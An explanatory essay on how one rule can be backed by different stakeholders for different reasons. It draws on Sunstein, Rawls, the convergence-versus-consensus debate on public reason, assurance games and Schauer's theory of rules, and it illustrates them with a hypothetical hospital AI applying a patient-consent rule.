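# When the same rule serves different values for different stakeholders

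## What does it mean for one rule to serve different values?

People often agree on a rule while disagreeing about why it is good. One resident may support a speed limit near a school because it prevents injuries, and a neighbour because slower traffic is quieter. The two rarely have reason to argue about it. Such agreements are usually called "incompletely theorized", after the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Political philosophers and computer scientists have their own accounts of how they work. The subject now matters in practice to developers of AI systems, who write rules with many people in mind and then leave a model to apply them.

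A rule is a standard that requires, forbids or permits an action in stated conditions. Researchers who study groups of interacting software agents usually call it a "norm". A value is something that a person or group wants to promote or protect, such as privacy or safety. Values come in degrees and people weigh them against one another, whereas a person normally either keeps a rule or breaks it. The stakeholders, or parties, are the people and groups who make the rule, accept it or feel its effects. A purpose is the value that a party wants a rule to serve, so one rule can have several purposes. A rule's wording is what it literally says, regardless of what anyone hoped to achieve by it.

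"Value" is the least precise of these terms. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, to identify their underlying theory of human values. Its premise is that the field has hardly examined what human values are or whose values should count. A minimal definition of a value, "something a party wants to promote or protect," settles neither question, but it does distinguish values from rules.

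In a hypothetical hospital, the AI system that manages patients' records may release a record only with the patient's written consent. Patients support this rule because they want privacy, the hospital's lawyers because signed forms show who authorised what, and doctors because patients speak openly when they believe their records are safe. If an insurer requests a record without a signed consent form, the system refuses. If the insurer returns with the form, the system sends the record. Both outcomes satisfy all three groups, so someone who watched a thousand such requests could not tell from the system's behaviour which of the three purposes it was serving.

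### Agreement without a shared theory

Sunstein asked how courts reach decisions when judges disagree about basic principles, as other citizens do, and have many cases and little time. He answered that judges agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without trying to settle the fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

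Sunstein develops this idea more fully in his Tanner Lectures at Harvard, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). He says that to theorize a subject completely, a person would have to accept both a general theory and every step that connects it to a concrete conclusion. Hardly anyone does this, and groups do it even less. People can accept a general theory without agreeing on what it implies in a particular case, or accept a conclusion without agreeing on a theory that supports it.

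In an agreement on an abstraction, people share a general principle but disagree about cases. For example, they may all believe in racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Similarly, legislators may require a new agency's regulations to be "feasible" or to provide "a margin of safety" without saying how wide the margin is. In an agreement on a particular rule or result, people share the concrete conclusion but disagree about the reasons for it. They can accept that a 60 mph limit makes sense, and that it applies to the defendant Jones, without much of a theory of criminal punishment. The lectures also allow for a middle position, in which people share a principle of medium generality but disagree about both the theory above it and the cases below it. *The Autonomy of Law in Law and Economics* (Sunstein, 1997) uses the speed limit again, as an example of a law that both utilitarians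 (who judge actions by their effects on welfare) and Kantians (who judge them by duties owed to persons) can endorse. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that agreements on abstractions such as freedom of speech make it possible to write a constitution, while agreements on particular doctrines and practices make it possible to live under one.

Endangered species protection is the closest of Sunstein's examples to the hospital case. Some supporters believe that people have obligations to species or to nature itself. Others care about ecological stability, and still others hope that obscure species will yield medicines. These reasons bear much more directly on how the law is applied than a dispute between utilitarians and Kantians does. Two drivers with opposed moral philosophies may never disagree about what a speed limit means. But suppose biologists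 find a beetle with no medical promise and no measurable role in its ecosystem. Supporters who believe in obligations to species still want to save it, while those who hoped for medicines no longer have a reason to, although the law may still plainly cover it. The hospital's parties also differ over reasons that bear directly on how their rule is applied, so a case that divides them is more likely to arise.

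Sunstein's most detailed illustration of why people settle for such an agreement is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged them to punish according to just deserts, which meant ranking crimes by severity. But the members ranked crimes differently, and punishments could have kept rising as one member after another insisted that the crime at hand was worse than those already on the list. Others proposed deterrence, but no evidence linked small differences in punishment to the prevention of crime. The commission gave up on both theories, started mainly from average past sentences, and gave modest, specific reasons where it departed from them. Stephen Breyer, who served on the commission, later said that there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

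Sunstein argues that this approach helps people live together and show respect, because they leave each other's deepest commitments out of a dispute that does not need them. Those who lose a case "lose a decision, but not the world", since nobody has ruled their theory out and it may prevail another time. He also thinks the decisions may be better, because any single theory of free speech or property is likely to be too crude for the several goods at stake, and an agreement without a theory leaves room for moral views to change. Finally, he argues that the approach saves effort, because busy judges can take earlier decisions as fixed points, many of which an ambitious theorist would have to throw out.

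In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy, where some researchers concentrate on present harms such as algorithmic bias and others on the dangers of much more capable systems. They recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when a disagreement looks intractable and the parties share an urgent practical problem. The disagreement may be scientific or moral, and it counts as intractable if nobody can settle it soon or the parties lack the time to reason it through. Stix and Maas compare the nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s, whose public quarrels may have reduced their political influence, with the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles, kept to a few concrete goals and helped to prepare the 1972 treaty. Both examples describe efforts to influence policy, but neither follows a policy into later cases where its supporters' reasons might have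 supported different decisions.

Sunstein acknowledges the drawbacks of such agreement. Agreement on a rule does not prove that the rule is good. Everyone might agree on the meaning of a rule that bars people under twenty from working, and it would still be neither just nor efficient. The Sentencing Commission may have carried the ignorance or prejudice of past judges into its averages. Asking for a more general reason is one way people discover bias and inconsistency, and a group that declines to ask gives up that check. The agreement can also fail suddenly. Sunstein gives an anecdote about an unnamed American law school that hired new teachers successfully one case at a time until a decision required its members to agree on a theory of diversity. People who had agreed on each hire could not agree on the theory, and the school "stopped working well".

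Somebody must eventually choose the agency's margin of safety, and Sunstein observes that this task falls to people who were not parties to the agreement. Even the words of a concrete rule do not always give an answer. Sunstein discusses a dispute, adapted from a Kentucky case, about whether a woman hired to carry a child for a couple had broken a law against selling babies. Most of the judges thought she had not. They understood the ban as protecting existing children from risk and poor parents from pressure. They reasoned that this child would not have existed without the contract, and that the woman's position differed from that of a parent with a baby already born. The dissenting judges replied that surrogacy carried all the dangers of an ordinary sale.

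Neither side could reach a conclusion without some account of why the ban existed. Sunstein argues that both kept the account modest, and that the majority left the larger question to the legislature. That is a fair defence of the judges, but it depends on most people sharing a modest account, and at the hospital they don't. Even "the rule protects privacy", which is about as modest as an explanation can be, is the patients' explanation, and the lawyers and the doctors would each give a different one.

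### Shared reasons, different reasons and trades

People can all support a rule for the same reason or for different reasons. If patients, lawyers and doctors all wanted the consent rule only for the sake of privacy, a hard case might still divide them, but only over how best to protect privacy. In the example, they have different reasons, so a hard case can also divide them over whose reason should count.

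Stakeholders' values can differ even when one description covers them all. Privacy, a clear record and open conversation could all pass as parts of "trust in the hospital", and people can nearly always find a phrase that broad. But the AI system cannot use such a phrase to decide what to do when protecting privacy and keeping a clear record require different actions, so the disagreement remains. Relying on the phrase also replaces an agreement on a particular rule with an agreement on an abstraction, which leaves the hard cases unresolved.

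A trade looks the same from outside, but some stakeholders support the rule only in exchange for something else. For example, the doctors might dislike the consent rule because the forms slow them down. The lawyers want both the rule and a second signature on every prescription, which the doctors dislike far more. The doctors accept the consent rule, and in return the lawyers drop the second signature. Everyone now supports the consent rule, but the doctors' reason has nothing to do with patients' records.

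Political scientists call such exchanges logrolling, after the American settlers who helped roll each other's logs. *Logrolling* (Miller 1999), an encyclopedia entry, sets out the simplest form. Party A controls one issue and can choose x1 or x2. Party B controls another and can choose y1 or y2. A prefers x1 to x2 and y2 to y1, and B has the opposite preference on each issue. If each acts alone, A picks x1, B picks y1, and the outcome is (x1, y1). But if each cares more about the issue the other controls, both may prefer (x2, y2), which they can reach if each gives way on the issue it controls. In the hospital, suppose the doctors are A and the lawyers are B, x2 is the consent rule, and y2 is dropping the second signature. The doctors accept the consent rule as part of the bargain, though they would still rather not have it.

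We can therefore tell the two situations apart by asking whether a party would keep the rule if the rest of the bargain fell away. Doctors who value open conversation would keep it, but doctors who accepted it only as part of a trade would not. The difference affects how long an agreement lasts. Miller notes that outsiders cannot upset a deal between two parties who each control their own issue. They can upset one in a legislature, where members trade only votes. A package of local projects may win a majority, but the excluded members can then propose to strike out one project. Removing it benefits everyone except the few who were to receive it, so the package tends not to survive.

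It is hard to tell from the record which kind of agreement produced a rule. The working paper *Logrolling in Congress* had to look for trades indirectly, by matching roll-call votes across five legislatures with connections politicians had formed in their school years. Connected members tended to vote together, and how much they did so depended on how much a bill mattered to a member's own agenda. This is good evidence that trading happens, but a pattern across many votes does not show why a particular member supported a particular clause. Motives can also be mixed. A doctor may care about open conversation and also have won a concession, and Sunstein himself describes legislation as a range of judgments and compromises among people who are often self-interested.

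A trade changes the purposes that someone applying the rule can consult. If the doctors had accepted the consent rule as part of a trade, an AI system that asked what they wanted from it would learn that they wanted as little of it as possible. Extending the rule beyond its words to protect privacy would take from them something they never agreed to give, though the doctors in the original example might welcome the same extension.

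### Rules that an AI applies

A model specification, which some developers call a constitution, is a document in which an AI developer states how its models should behave, often with reasons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's specification its "formal framework for model behavior" and says the company wants AI that more people can "help shape". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that more than 1,000 users gave feedback in a pilot study, as part of OpenAI's testing of how well its models follow the document. People who approve of the same rule may do so for different reasons, and nobody needs to ask about those reasons until the decision in a particular case depends on them.

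The model is then in roughly the same position as Sunstein's agency officials. It took no part in the agreement but has to supply what the agreement left out. It does so in a very large number of conversations, many of them unlike anything the rule's writers had in mind.

In one respect a model's position is harder than a court's. Sunstein argued for leaving theory aside partly because the losers may win on another occasion, before other judges or with other facts. A single model can apply the same reading of a rule in every conversation that raises the same point. If that reading favours the lawyers' purpose over the patients', the patients lose each time, and they may not find out, since no one publishes an opinion explaining the choice. But uniformity also means that people in the same situation get the same treatment, and that a developer who notices a bad reading can try to correct it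 everywhere at once, which no court can do.

Suppose a patient at the hospital with both hands in plaster asks the AI system aloud to send their record to a specialist before an appointment that afternoon. The patient cannot sign anything, so the rule's wording forbids the release. Sending the record would not violate the patient's privacy, at least if privacy means control over the record, because the patient is the one asking. Refusing would not encourage patients to talk openly with doctors and might well discourage them. The lawyers have a reason to hesitate, since a spoken request is weaker evidence of consent than a signature, though a recording might satisfy them. This is a split case, meaning that the rule's wording and its purposes, or two of its purposes, call for different actions.

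The system could follow the rule's wording, act on one party's purpose, weigh the purposes together, or, if there is time, go back and ask the parties. All three groups accepted the wording, but following it here might serve none of the patients' or doctors' aims. Acting on the values avoids a pointless refusal, but then the system has to decide whose values count and how much, which the parties never settled.

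The hospital's parties could have settled in advance whether the AI system should go by the rule's wording or by the values behind it. Sunstein points out that law often restricts what an official may consider. Judges who interpret the Occupational Safety and Health Act, for example, are supposed to decide what it means, not what it ought to mean. The parties could likewise have told the system to keep to the words, or to depart from them in an emergency, and they would not have needed a common reason for that instruction either. Sunstein notes that people who agree that Congress should decide whether courts defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute hold that view on quite different grounds. But most rules come without any such instruction. The system has a sentence about written consent, three groups who meant different things by it, and a patient waiting for an answer.

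## Is a rule justified and stable if each party accepts it for its own reasons?

Sunstein's judges can agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. Political philosophers ask whether this kind of agreement is enough to justify a law that the state enforces against everyone. Some think a law is legitimate only if reasons that citizens share support it. Others think it is enough for each citizen to have a good reason of their own. They also disagree about which kind of agreement people are more likely to keep.

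### Why a rule needs a justification that everyone can accept

The argument assumes that people are free and equal, in the sense that nobody is naturally under another person's authority. This raises the question of what entitles the rest of society to enforce a law against people who voted against it. One old answer is that people owe obedience only to laws they have consented to, but hardly anyone has consented to the tax code. Another is that a law binds everyone if it is morally right. That answer is hard to apply when people disagree about what is right, since each side will sincerely believe that its own laws are the right ones.

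Public reason is meant to be a standard between consent and truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, its defenders ask whether a rule can be justified to everyone it applies to, whether or not they have actually agreed to it. Charles Larmore defends this test by arguing that making people conform by threats alone treats them as objects of coercion and ignores their ability to reason. Other philosophers defend it because they value the relationship between citizens who can each justify the law to the rest.

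In *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?*, Schultz-Bergin (2021) states the general requirement that a coercive arrangement is justified in a public only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. Most of the disagreement is about who belongs to the public and what can count as a reason.

P cannot be the actual population, because some objections should not count, such as that of a man who objects to the law against murder because he wants to kill his rival. Philosophers therefore ask what people would accept if they were better informed and reasoned well, which they call idealizing them. John Rawls, whose work most of this debate is about, idealized people a good deal. His public consists of "reasonable" persons, who want fair terms of cooperation and accept that others can disagree with them in good faith. Gerald Gaus, one of his critics, idealized people less. The members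 of his public keep their own values and hold the beliefs they would be justified in holding after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning. Gaus's public is closer to the people who have to live under the rules, but its members will find it harder to agree.

### Different doctrines, shared arguments

Rawls set out principles for a just society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people living under these principles would continue to act justly because they would come to see doing so as part of a good life for themselves. He later gave up this argument because it assumed that citizens would share certain ideals, and in a free society not all of them will. *The Fragility of Consensus* (Thrasher and Vallier, 2015) and *In Search of a Stable Consensus* (Hédoin, 2023) both treat this problem as the main reason for the new theory in Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993).

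The new theory starts from what Rawls called reasonable pluralism. People in a free society come to hold different religious, moral and philosophical outlooks, or "comprehensive doctrines", even when everyone thinks carefully. Rawls called the causes of this disagreement the "burdens of judgment". Evidence is often complicated and conflicting. People who agree on what matters can still weigh it differently, and their life experience affects how they weigh it. Concepts are vague and leave hard cases. None of this is anyone's fault, so better education or more goodwill would not end the disagreement.

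People who disagree can settle for a truce. Rawls's example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion. Each side put up with the other because it could not win, and would have stopped if it had gained the upper hand. Rawls called this a modus vivendi. The hospital's doctors were in a similar position when, in one version of the example, they accepted the consent rule only as part of a trade.

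Rawls hoped for something firmer, which he called an overlapping consensus. Citizens first work out a political conception of justice, a set of principles for society's basic institutions that people can state without relying on any one doctrine. It draws on ideas already familiar in a democracy, such as the freedom and equality of citizens. Each citizen then looks for reasons within their own doctrine to support it. One may support religious freedom because they believe God wants faith to be freely given, and another because they believe people should direct their own lives. Once all reasonable citizens have found such reasons, Rawls said, the conception is publicly justified. Citizens do not need to examine one another's doctrines, and give weight only to the fact that the doctrines overlap.

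A society with such a consensus would have what Rawls called stability for the right reasons. People would follow the principles from moral motives, so a change in the balance of power would not give them a reason to stop. A Protestant who believed in religious freedom would still tolerate Catholics after Protestants gained power.

Rawls thought citizens could accept the shared principles for different reasons, but that when they argue about a particular law, they should appeal to political values that all of them can accept. He called this the duty of civility, a moral duty that the state should not enforce. It applies most strongly to judges, legislators and candidates for office. In the final version of his view, people may bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, provided that in due course they also offer sufficient reasons based on those shared values.

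The consensus view holds that a justification must rest on reasons people share or could share. In its strictest form, which Jürgen Habermas may have held, everyone must accept a rule for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Rawls's looser form with two citizens, Albert and Betty. Albert supports a law because it promotes equality of opportunity, and Betty supports it because it protects freedom of religion. They rank the reasons differently, but the law meets Rawls's standard because each accepts the other's reason as valid.

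The hospital's rule may satisfy this looser test. The lawyers care most about a clear record, but they presumably agree that privacy counts for something, and the patients can see why a hospital would want to know who authorised what. Rawls applied public reason only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so he would not have demanded it of a hospital's rule about records. Other philosophers extend the idea that far. Gaus, for example, applied it to all of social morality, including the ordinary rules by which people tell one another what to do.

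### Letting each party keep its own reason

Suppose a fourth group of the hospital's patients supports the consent rule only because their religion forbids them to let strangers know about their bodies. The other groups give that religion's commands no weight, so under the consensus view this reason cannot help to justify the rule. Gaus and Kevin Vallier, who have done most to develop the alternative, known as the convergence view, think that it can. In *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, Vallier (2010) distinguishes consensus theorists, who allow only common or shared reasons into public justification, from convergence theorists, who also admit reasons that come from one person's comprehensive doctrine.

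Holders of the convergence view think a rule can do without shared reasons, though they don't object to them. Public reason began with the individual who has to obey, and that individual needs a sufficient reason to accept the rule. If the religious patients have one, it is hard to see what they gain when the lawyers share it. Gaus also argued from everyday morality. We resent people who break a rule, and resentment makes sense only if we think they had reason to keep it. People's reasons depend on what they justifiably believe, so those reasons will differ from person to person.

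Gaus and Vallier also accuse Rawls's followers of abandoning the pluralism that made public reason necessary. If we idealize citizens until they all reason from the same values, we are in effect consulting only one citizen. Consensus theorists also ask religious citizens to keep the convictions that matter most to them out of politics, and Gaus and Vallier doubt that this respects these citizens.

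Supporters of the convergence view acknowledge that if an unshared reason can help to justify a rule, it can also defeat one. Vallier has called this the view's "troubling dark side". For example, some patients may belong to a faith that requires families to be told about serious illness. A consensus theorist can set aside their religious objection when deciding whether the consent rule is justified, but a convergence theorist has to consider it. If it gives even one patient a conclusive reason to reject the rule, the rule is not justified to everyone.

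Some critics also doubt that people can offer such justifications sincerely. If Albert thinks Betty's religion is false, can he honestly say that it gives her a good reason to obey? Gaus and Vallier can reply that people are often justified in believing something that others reject, because they start from different evidence and commitments. Jonathan Quong objects that this reply relies on a disputed theory of justification, although public reason was supposed to avoid disputed theories. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* (Billingham 2016) defends the convergence view against the charge of insincerity. The difficulty is more serious when one party thinks another's reason is nonsense, but it hardly arises in the hospital, because a lawyer needs no theory of knowledge to believe that privacy gives patients a good reason to want a consent form.

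### Autonomy, anarchy and disagreement about what is justified

Rousseau wanted to find a form of society in which each person, though united with everyone else, would "obey himself alone". Some philosophers think that citizens can do this only if they share reasons. Paul Weithman has raised this objection to the convergence view, as has Neufeld (2019) in *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy*. Rawls described public reasoning as the reasoning of equal citizens who impose rules on one another as a single body. Neufeld explains this idea using Michael Bratman's theory of shared intentions, which is about what distinguishes acting together from acting side by side. Citizens who reason together form what Neufeld calls a "civic people", and have full political autonomy as its members. Neufeld argues that citizens cannot have this autonomy under the convergence view because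 they do not give the law to themselves as a group, even though each may have a reason to accept it.

Gaus quoted the same passage from Rousseau in support of his own theory. If a law fits my own reasons, I follow my own judgment when I obey it, and I would be less free if I had to set those reasons aside before discussing the law. Rousseauvian or Kantian autonomy is also a contested ideal, so a theory designed for people who disagree about ideals cannot easily insist on it. Weithman and Neufeld identify something citizens might want that convergence may not give them. But a citizen who lacks it can still have sufficient reason to accept each law, so the objection does not show that the laws are unjustified.

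The charge of anarchy is more direct. David Enoch thinks that if we idealize people only moderately, as Gaus and Vallier do, then for every law, somebody will have grounds to reject it. Schultz-Bergin sets out Enoch's argument in two premises: everything is controversial among moderately idealized people, and if everything is controversial, nothing is justifiable to all of them. It follows that no law is legitimate.

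Schultz-Bergin rejects both premises. To show that people can disagree about everything and still find something justifiable to all of them, Schultz-Bergin imagines three friends choosing a restaurant. Aly is a vegan and wants to try a new vegan place, Barry wants a steakhouse, and Chris mostly wants company. If controversy ruled out justification, as Enoch's argument assumes, no restaurant would be justifiable to both Aly and Barry. But they disagree only about which restaurant is best. To find out what each could accept, we should compare every restaurant with not having dinner together, which is what happens if they fail to agree. Barry may grumble about the vegan restaurant and still prefer it to eating without his friends. Aly might prefer no shared dinner to a restaurant that serves exotic meats, but by ruling it out she also gives up the company. Every restaurant that all three prefer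 to no shared dinner is justified to all of them, and they can choose among those by any procedure that is itself justified to them.

Chris then suggests an Indian restaurant where half the menu is vegan. Each friend can order separately, so they no longer have to decide together whether to eat meat. Schultz-Bergin thinks liberal rights such as private property often work like this, by letting individuals decide for themselves what they could not have agreed on together.

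In the hospital, a doctor may prefer a recorded spoken request to a signed form. If the doctor would still rather have the signed form than no rule about records at all, the consent rule is justified to the doctor. This is a good answer to the claim that disagreement alone defeats a rule. It has less force against people who would lose little without a common rule, and some critics have argued that libertarians, who want a minimal state, could veto almost everything. Schultz-Bergin responds by demanding a justification for every coercive arrangement, not just some, and argues that the resulting theory is more open to social justice policies than people usually think. Schultz-Bergin also concedes that on some questions there may be no option that everyone prefers to having no rule.

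Steven Wall raised a different difficulty, which is that people disagree about which laws are justified to everyone as well as about which laws are good. Suppose a law is justified to every citizen, but Ann sincerely believes it is not. A convergence theorist could require both that a law be justified to everyone and that everyone regard it as justified. Billingham (2017), in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, calls this the conjunctive approach and agrees with Wall that it threatens anarchism, since a citizen who is merely mistaken could then block a law. Alternatively, the theorist could say the law is legitimate whatever Ann believes about it. But then the state imposes on Ann a judgment she does not accept, which convergence theorists said it should not do.

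Billingham defends this non-conjunctive approach. He thinks people should follow the correct account of public justification even when some citizens do not consider the enacted laws justified. That seems right as a reading of the theory, which was always about the reasons people have, whether or not they recognise them. In practice, though, somebody has to decide whether Ann has a sufficient reason, and may decide against her own opinion. An official who applies a convergent rule therefore needs to know a good deal about each party's reasons, and cannot simply take the party's word for what they support.

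### Whether people will keep the rule

A rule can be justified to everyone and still collapse, because people may doubt that others will keep it. Rawls thought that most citizens of a just society would have a sense of justice strong enough to resist the temptation to cheat while others cooperate. But they would not want others to take advantage of them, so they would do their share only if they were confident that enough others would do theirs. Hédoin represents this assurance problem as a game between two people, who each choose whether to act rightly or wrongly. In each cell of the table, the first number is what person 1 gets and the second what person 2 gets.

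| | Person 2 acts rightly | Person 2 acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Person 1 acts rightly** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Person 1 acts wrongly** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If person 2 acts rightly, person 1 does best to act rightly too, and gets 3 instead of 2. If person 2 acts wrongly, person 1 does best to act wrongly, and gets 1 instead of 0. Both acting rightly and both acting wrongly are therefore stable outcomes. Both people prefer the first, but neither can reach it alone. Let p be the probability person 1 assigns to person 2 acting rightly. Acting rightly is then worth 3p on average, and acting wrongly is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so acting rightly is better only if p is greater than one half. Person 2 is making the same calculation, so person 1 also has to consider what person 2 believes about person 1, and so on without end.

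Many of Rawls's readers, including Weithman and Stephen Macedo, think he meant public reason to supply the missing confidence. Citizens who argue in shared terms show one another that they accept the shared principles. If they do this long enough, everyone comes to know that everyone accepts the principles, and that everyone else knows it too. On this reading, Rawls had a practical as well as a moral reason for wanting shared arguments.

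Thrasher and Vallier argue that assurance of this kind is fragile because a person who intends to cheat can talk about freedom and equality as easily as anyone else. Game theorists call such communication cheap talk. In Hédoin's table, even someone who plans to act wrongly wants the other person to act rightly, because that raises their own payoff from 1 to 2. Everyone therefore has a motive to sound trustworthy, which makes sounding trustworthy weak evidence of a person's intentions. This conclusion depends on the payoffs, however. In Thrasher and Vallier's table for their own version of the game, a person who does not comply gets 3 whatever the other person does, and so has nothing to gain by deceiving anyone.

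Thrasher and Vallier also describe a problem that arises when everybody is sincere. Rawls allowed citizens to use religious arguments as long as shared ones follow in due course. But when someone in the United States argues for restricting abortion in religious language, for example, listeners may be unable to tell whether the speaker accepts the shared principles and is expressing them in religious terms, or has rejected them. Small misunderstandings can spread because people copy what others appear to believe. Similarly, in a laboratory market that Vernon Smith and David Porter set up, traders went on buying and selling an asset after its underlying value had fallen to zero.

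The experimental evidence on talk is mixed, as Thrasher and Vallier acknowledge. People generally cooperate more when they can talk first, especially face to face, though the effect shrinks as they interact more often. In one experiment by Rick Wilson and Jane Sell, people cooperated less when they could make announcements before each round. Most of these experiments used small groups and low stakes. They give some reason to doubt that talk can keep a large society stable, but they do not show how often a society would become unstable for this reason. The comparison between citizens and traders in a bubble is also only an analogy.

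Thrasher and Vallier propose that citizens rely on public rules instead of public reasons. Drivers at a crossroads could try to assure one another with eye contact and hand signals, but a traffic light works much better. Each driver follows the light because the others do, and nobody needs to know why anyone else wants to get across safely. Following the economist Herbert Gintis, Thrasher and Vallier call such a signal a choreographer. Courts, statutes and settled customs can also be choreographers if people recognise them. Citizens may then respect a court for different reasons and still be confident that others will obey its decisions. Thrasher and Vallier admit that something may be lost when citizens no longer know one another's reasons, such as fellow feeling, but they do not think stability is lost.

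Kogelmann and Stich (2016), in *When Public Reason Fails Us*, also think that Rawls's solution fails, but they want citizens to talk more about their different reasons. In what they call convergence discourse, people defend a law with the reasons that different citizens actually have, including religious ones. They argue that this works as a costly signal, which is why their subtitle compares it to a blood oath. Anyone can repeat a phrase about equality, but to show a Muslim, a Catholic and an atheist that each has reason to support a law, a speaker has to learn what all of them believe. Someone who did not care about justifying the law to them would probably not bother. The signal works better as society becomes more diverse, which is striking because Rawls had treated diversity as a problem. However, this result comes from a model of signaling, not from observing people. Kogelmann and Stich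 themselves say that their argument is not a conclusive case for preferring convergence discourse to public reason.

Among defenders of shared reasons, Lori Watson and Christie Hartley reply that citizens who rely on unshared reasons fail to assure one another that they are committed to public reasoning at all. Fryfogle (2018) argues in *The Fragility of Convergence* that the deep pluralism that worries convergence theorists would also undermine the assurance that convergence is supposed to offer. This seems a fair point against Kogelmann and Stich, because the less familiar I am with a neighbour's religion, the harder it is for me to judge whether an argument based on it is serious.

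Gillian Hadfield and Stephen Macedo think public reason can provide assurance if people share a way of classifying conduct. They draw on a model of a market in which an institution announces which actions count as cheating. Buyers then know whom to boycott, and sellers behave because they expect a boycott if they cheat. They see public reason as the common logic that lets a whole population make such judgments. Hédoin objects that they do not explain how this logic becomes common knowledge, and tries to explain it. In Hédoin's account, people who regard themselves as members of one political community assume that the others notice the same public events and draw the same conclusions. When an official defends a decision with public reasons, each member expects the others to act rightly and believes that they share this expectation.

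Hédoin admits that this solution is fragile if some people are unreasonable, meaning that they will act wrongly whatever others do. Hun Chung has proved that however small their share of the population, one can construct a game whose only stable outcome is that everyone acts wrongly. But a society with a few such people need not end up that way. With the payoffs in the table, acting rightly would still be the better choice if everyone knew that one person in ten was unreasonable and expected the rest to act rightly. Chung's result depends on what people are unsure of, particularly what others know about them.

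These disputes have limited bearing on the hospital. The AI system will apply the consent rule even without assurance that others will comply, and the doctors are unlikely to start leaking records just because they suspect that the lawyers value privacy less than they do. But the groups need confidence that the system will apply the rule as they understand it. The rule can give them that confidence, much as a traffic light does, if they can all see what it requires and the system applies it openly.

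### When one party's reason has lapsed

Suppose a patient has published her entire medical record online, and an insurer then asks the hospital for the same record without a signed form. The patient no longer has much privacy reason to want the form, at least for this record, but the lawyers still want it just as much. Is the rule still justified to her in this case?

On the consensus view, a rule that each party accepts for its own reasons may well be justified and stable. The official who applies the rule can appeal to any reason that all the parties accept as valid, whichever party cares about it most. The patient can recognise that a hospital has good reason to keep clear evidence of who authorised a release, so the lawyers' reason can help to justify the rule to her as well. It would be different if the rule rested only on privacy, or if she had grounds to think the lawyers' concern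 was invalid.

The shared reasons may also fail to settle a case. Critics of public reason call it indeterminate when shared reasons support no answer, and inconclusive when they support several without showing which is best. Brian Kogelmann argues that people can exploit this by choosing whichever public reasons suit their private interests. An official could do the same and still seem respectable.

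On the convergence view, the lawyers' reason does not justify anything to the patient unless she has that reason too. The answer then depends on whether the rule must be justified to her as a whole or each time it is applied. If as a whole, she should compare it with having no rule about records, as Schultz-Bergin's friends compared each restaurant with no dinner. She will probably still prefer the rule, because it protects whatever goes into her record next year. Similarly, Barry can have sufficient reason to accept the vegan restaurant even if he dislikes the soup. But if each application needs its own justification, the patient has no privacy reason to accept this one, and the official cannot use the lawyers' reason to justify it to her.

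Gaus, Vallier and Schultz-Bergin mostly write about justifying rules and laws, and their argument works better at that level. People value rules partly because they can rely on them, and nobody could rely on a rule that lapsed whenever one party's reason didn't fit the facts. But if most patients published their records, patients as a group might no longer have sufficient reason to accept the rule. On the convergence view, it would then no longer be justified to everyone, though a consensus theorist could still defend it with the lawyers' reason.

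It also doesn't follow that the rule should have no exceptions. All three groups prefer the present consent rule to no rule, but they might also prefer a version with an exception for published records to no rule. Both versions would then be acceptable to everyone. Under the convergence view, an acceptable rule becomes justified only if people arrive at it by a procedure that is itself justified to all of them, or if it develops gradually as a social custom. If an official adds the exception unilaterally, neither condition is met unless the parties had reason to give the official that power.

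Macedo and others have complained that the convergence view has unwelcome consequences for how officials interpret and apply laws. The complaint is understandable, since a judge who asks what purpose a convergent law serves will find several, and perhaps none that matters to everyone. Thrasher and Vallier would leave the question to a court or another body whose decisions people already respect, and they count a judge's verdict among the signals that can coordinate citizens. This helps only if the parties recognise such a body. The hospital's groups agreed on a rule about signatures but may never have discussed who could make exceptions to it. The patient who published her record therefore has a reasonable complaint about the form, but on either view it is probably too slight to excuse the hospital from asking her to sign.

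## What happens when circumstances pull the values apart?

A patient who has published her own record no longer has much privacy reason to want a consent form, but she has no privacy reason to object to one either. Cases are harder when following the rule would work against one party's purpose but still serve another's. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained how following a rule can fail to serve the purpose behind it. His account needs some adjustment for rules that have several purposes.

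### Rules that cover too much or too little

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, starts from the fact that a rule applies to a whole class of events. People choose the class because most of its members have some feature that matters to them, and Schauer calls the reason for the choice the rule's background justification. For example, the justification for a minimum driving age of sixteen is that only responsible people should drive. But age is an imperfect guide to responsibility. The law is over-inclusive because it covers cases its justification does not, such as responsible fifteen-year-olds. It is also under-inclusive because it misses cases its justification covers, such as reckless adults.

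A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign is over-inclusive when a well-behaved guide dog arrives, and under-inclusive when someone brings a pig or a bear. Even a rule that seems to fit its justification perfectly can fail to serve it in circumstances nobody imagined when writing the rule. When such a counterexample turns up, people have to decide whether to keep or revise the rule. As DeCew points out in a review of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer does not think this makes such rules defective.

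An official who treats a rule as transparent decides by the rule's justification, and so lets in the guide dog. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making, and it makes the rule only a rule of thumb. An official who treats the rule as entrenched follows it even when the result is wrong by the rule's own justification. In Schauer's view, a rule exists only to the extent that people entrench it. Schauer also describes a position in between, rule-sensitive particularism, in which the official decides each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule as one of them.

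Schauer notes that turning away the pig seems to assert more authority than admitting the guide dog, because an official who extends a rule forbids something its makers did not. But this impression depends on which official mistakes we think are worse. At the hospital, the AI system narrows the consent rule when it releases a record without a form, and extends the rule when it withholds a record despite having one. Nobody can take back a record once an insurer has read it, but the system can usually send a withheld record later. Extending the rule may therefore be more cautious there, except when the delay does harm.

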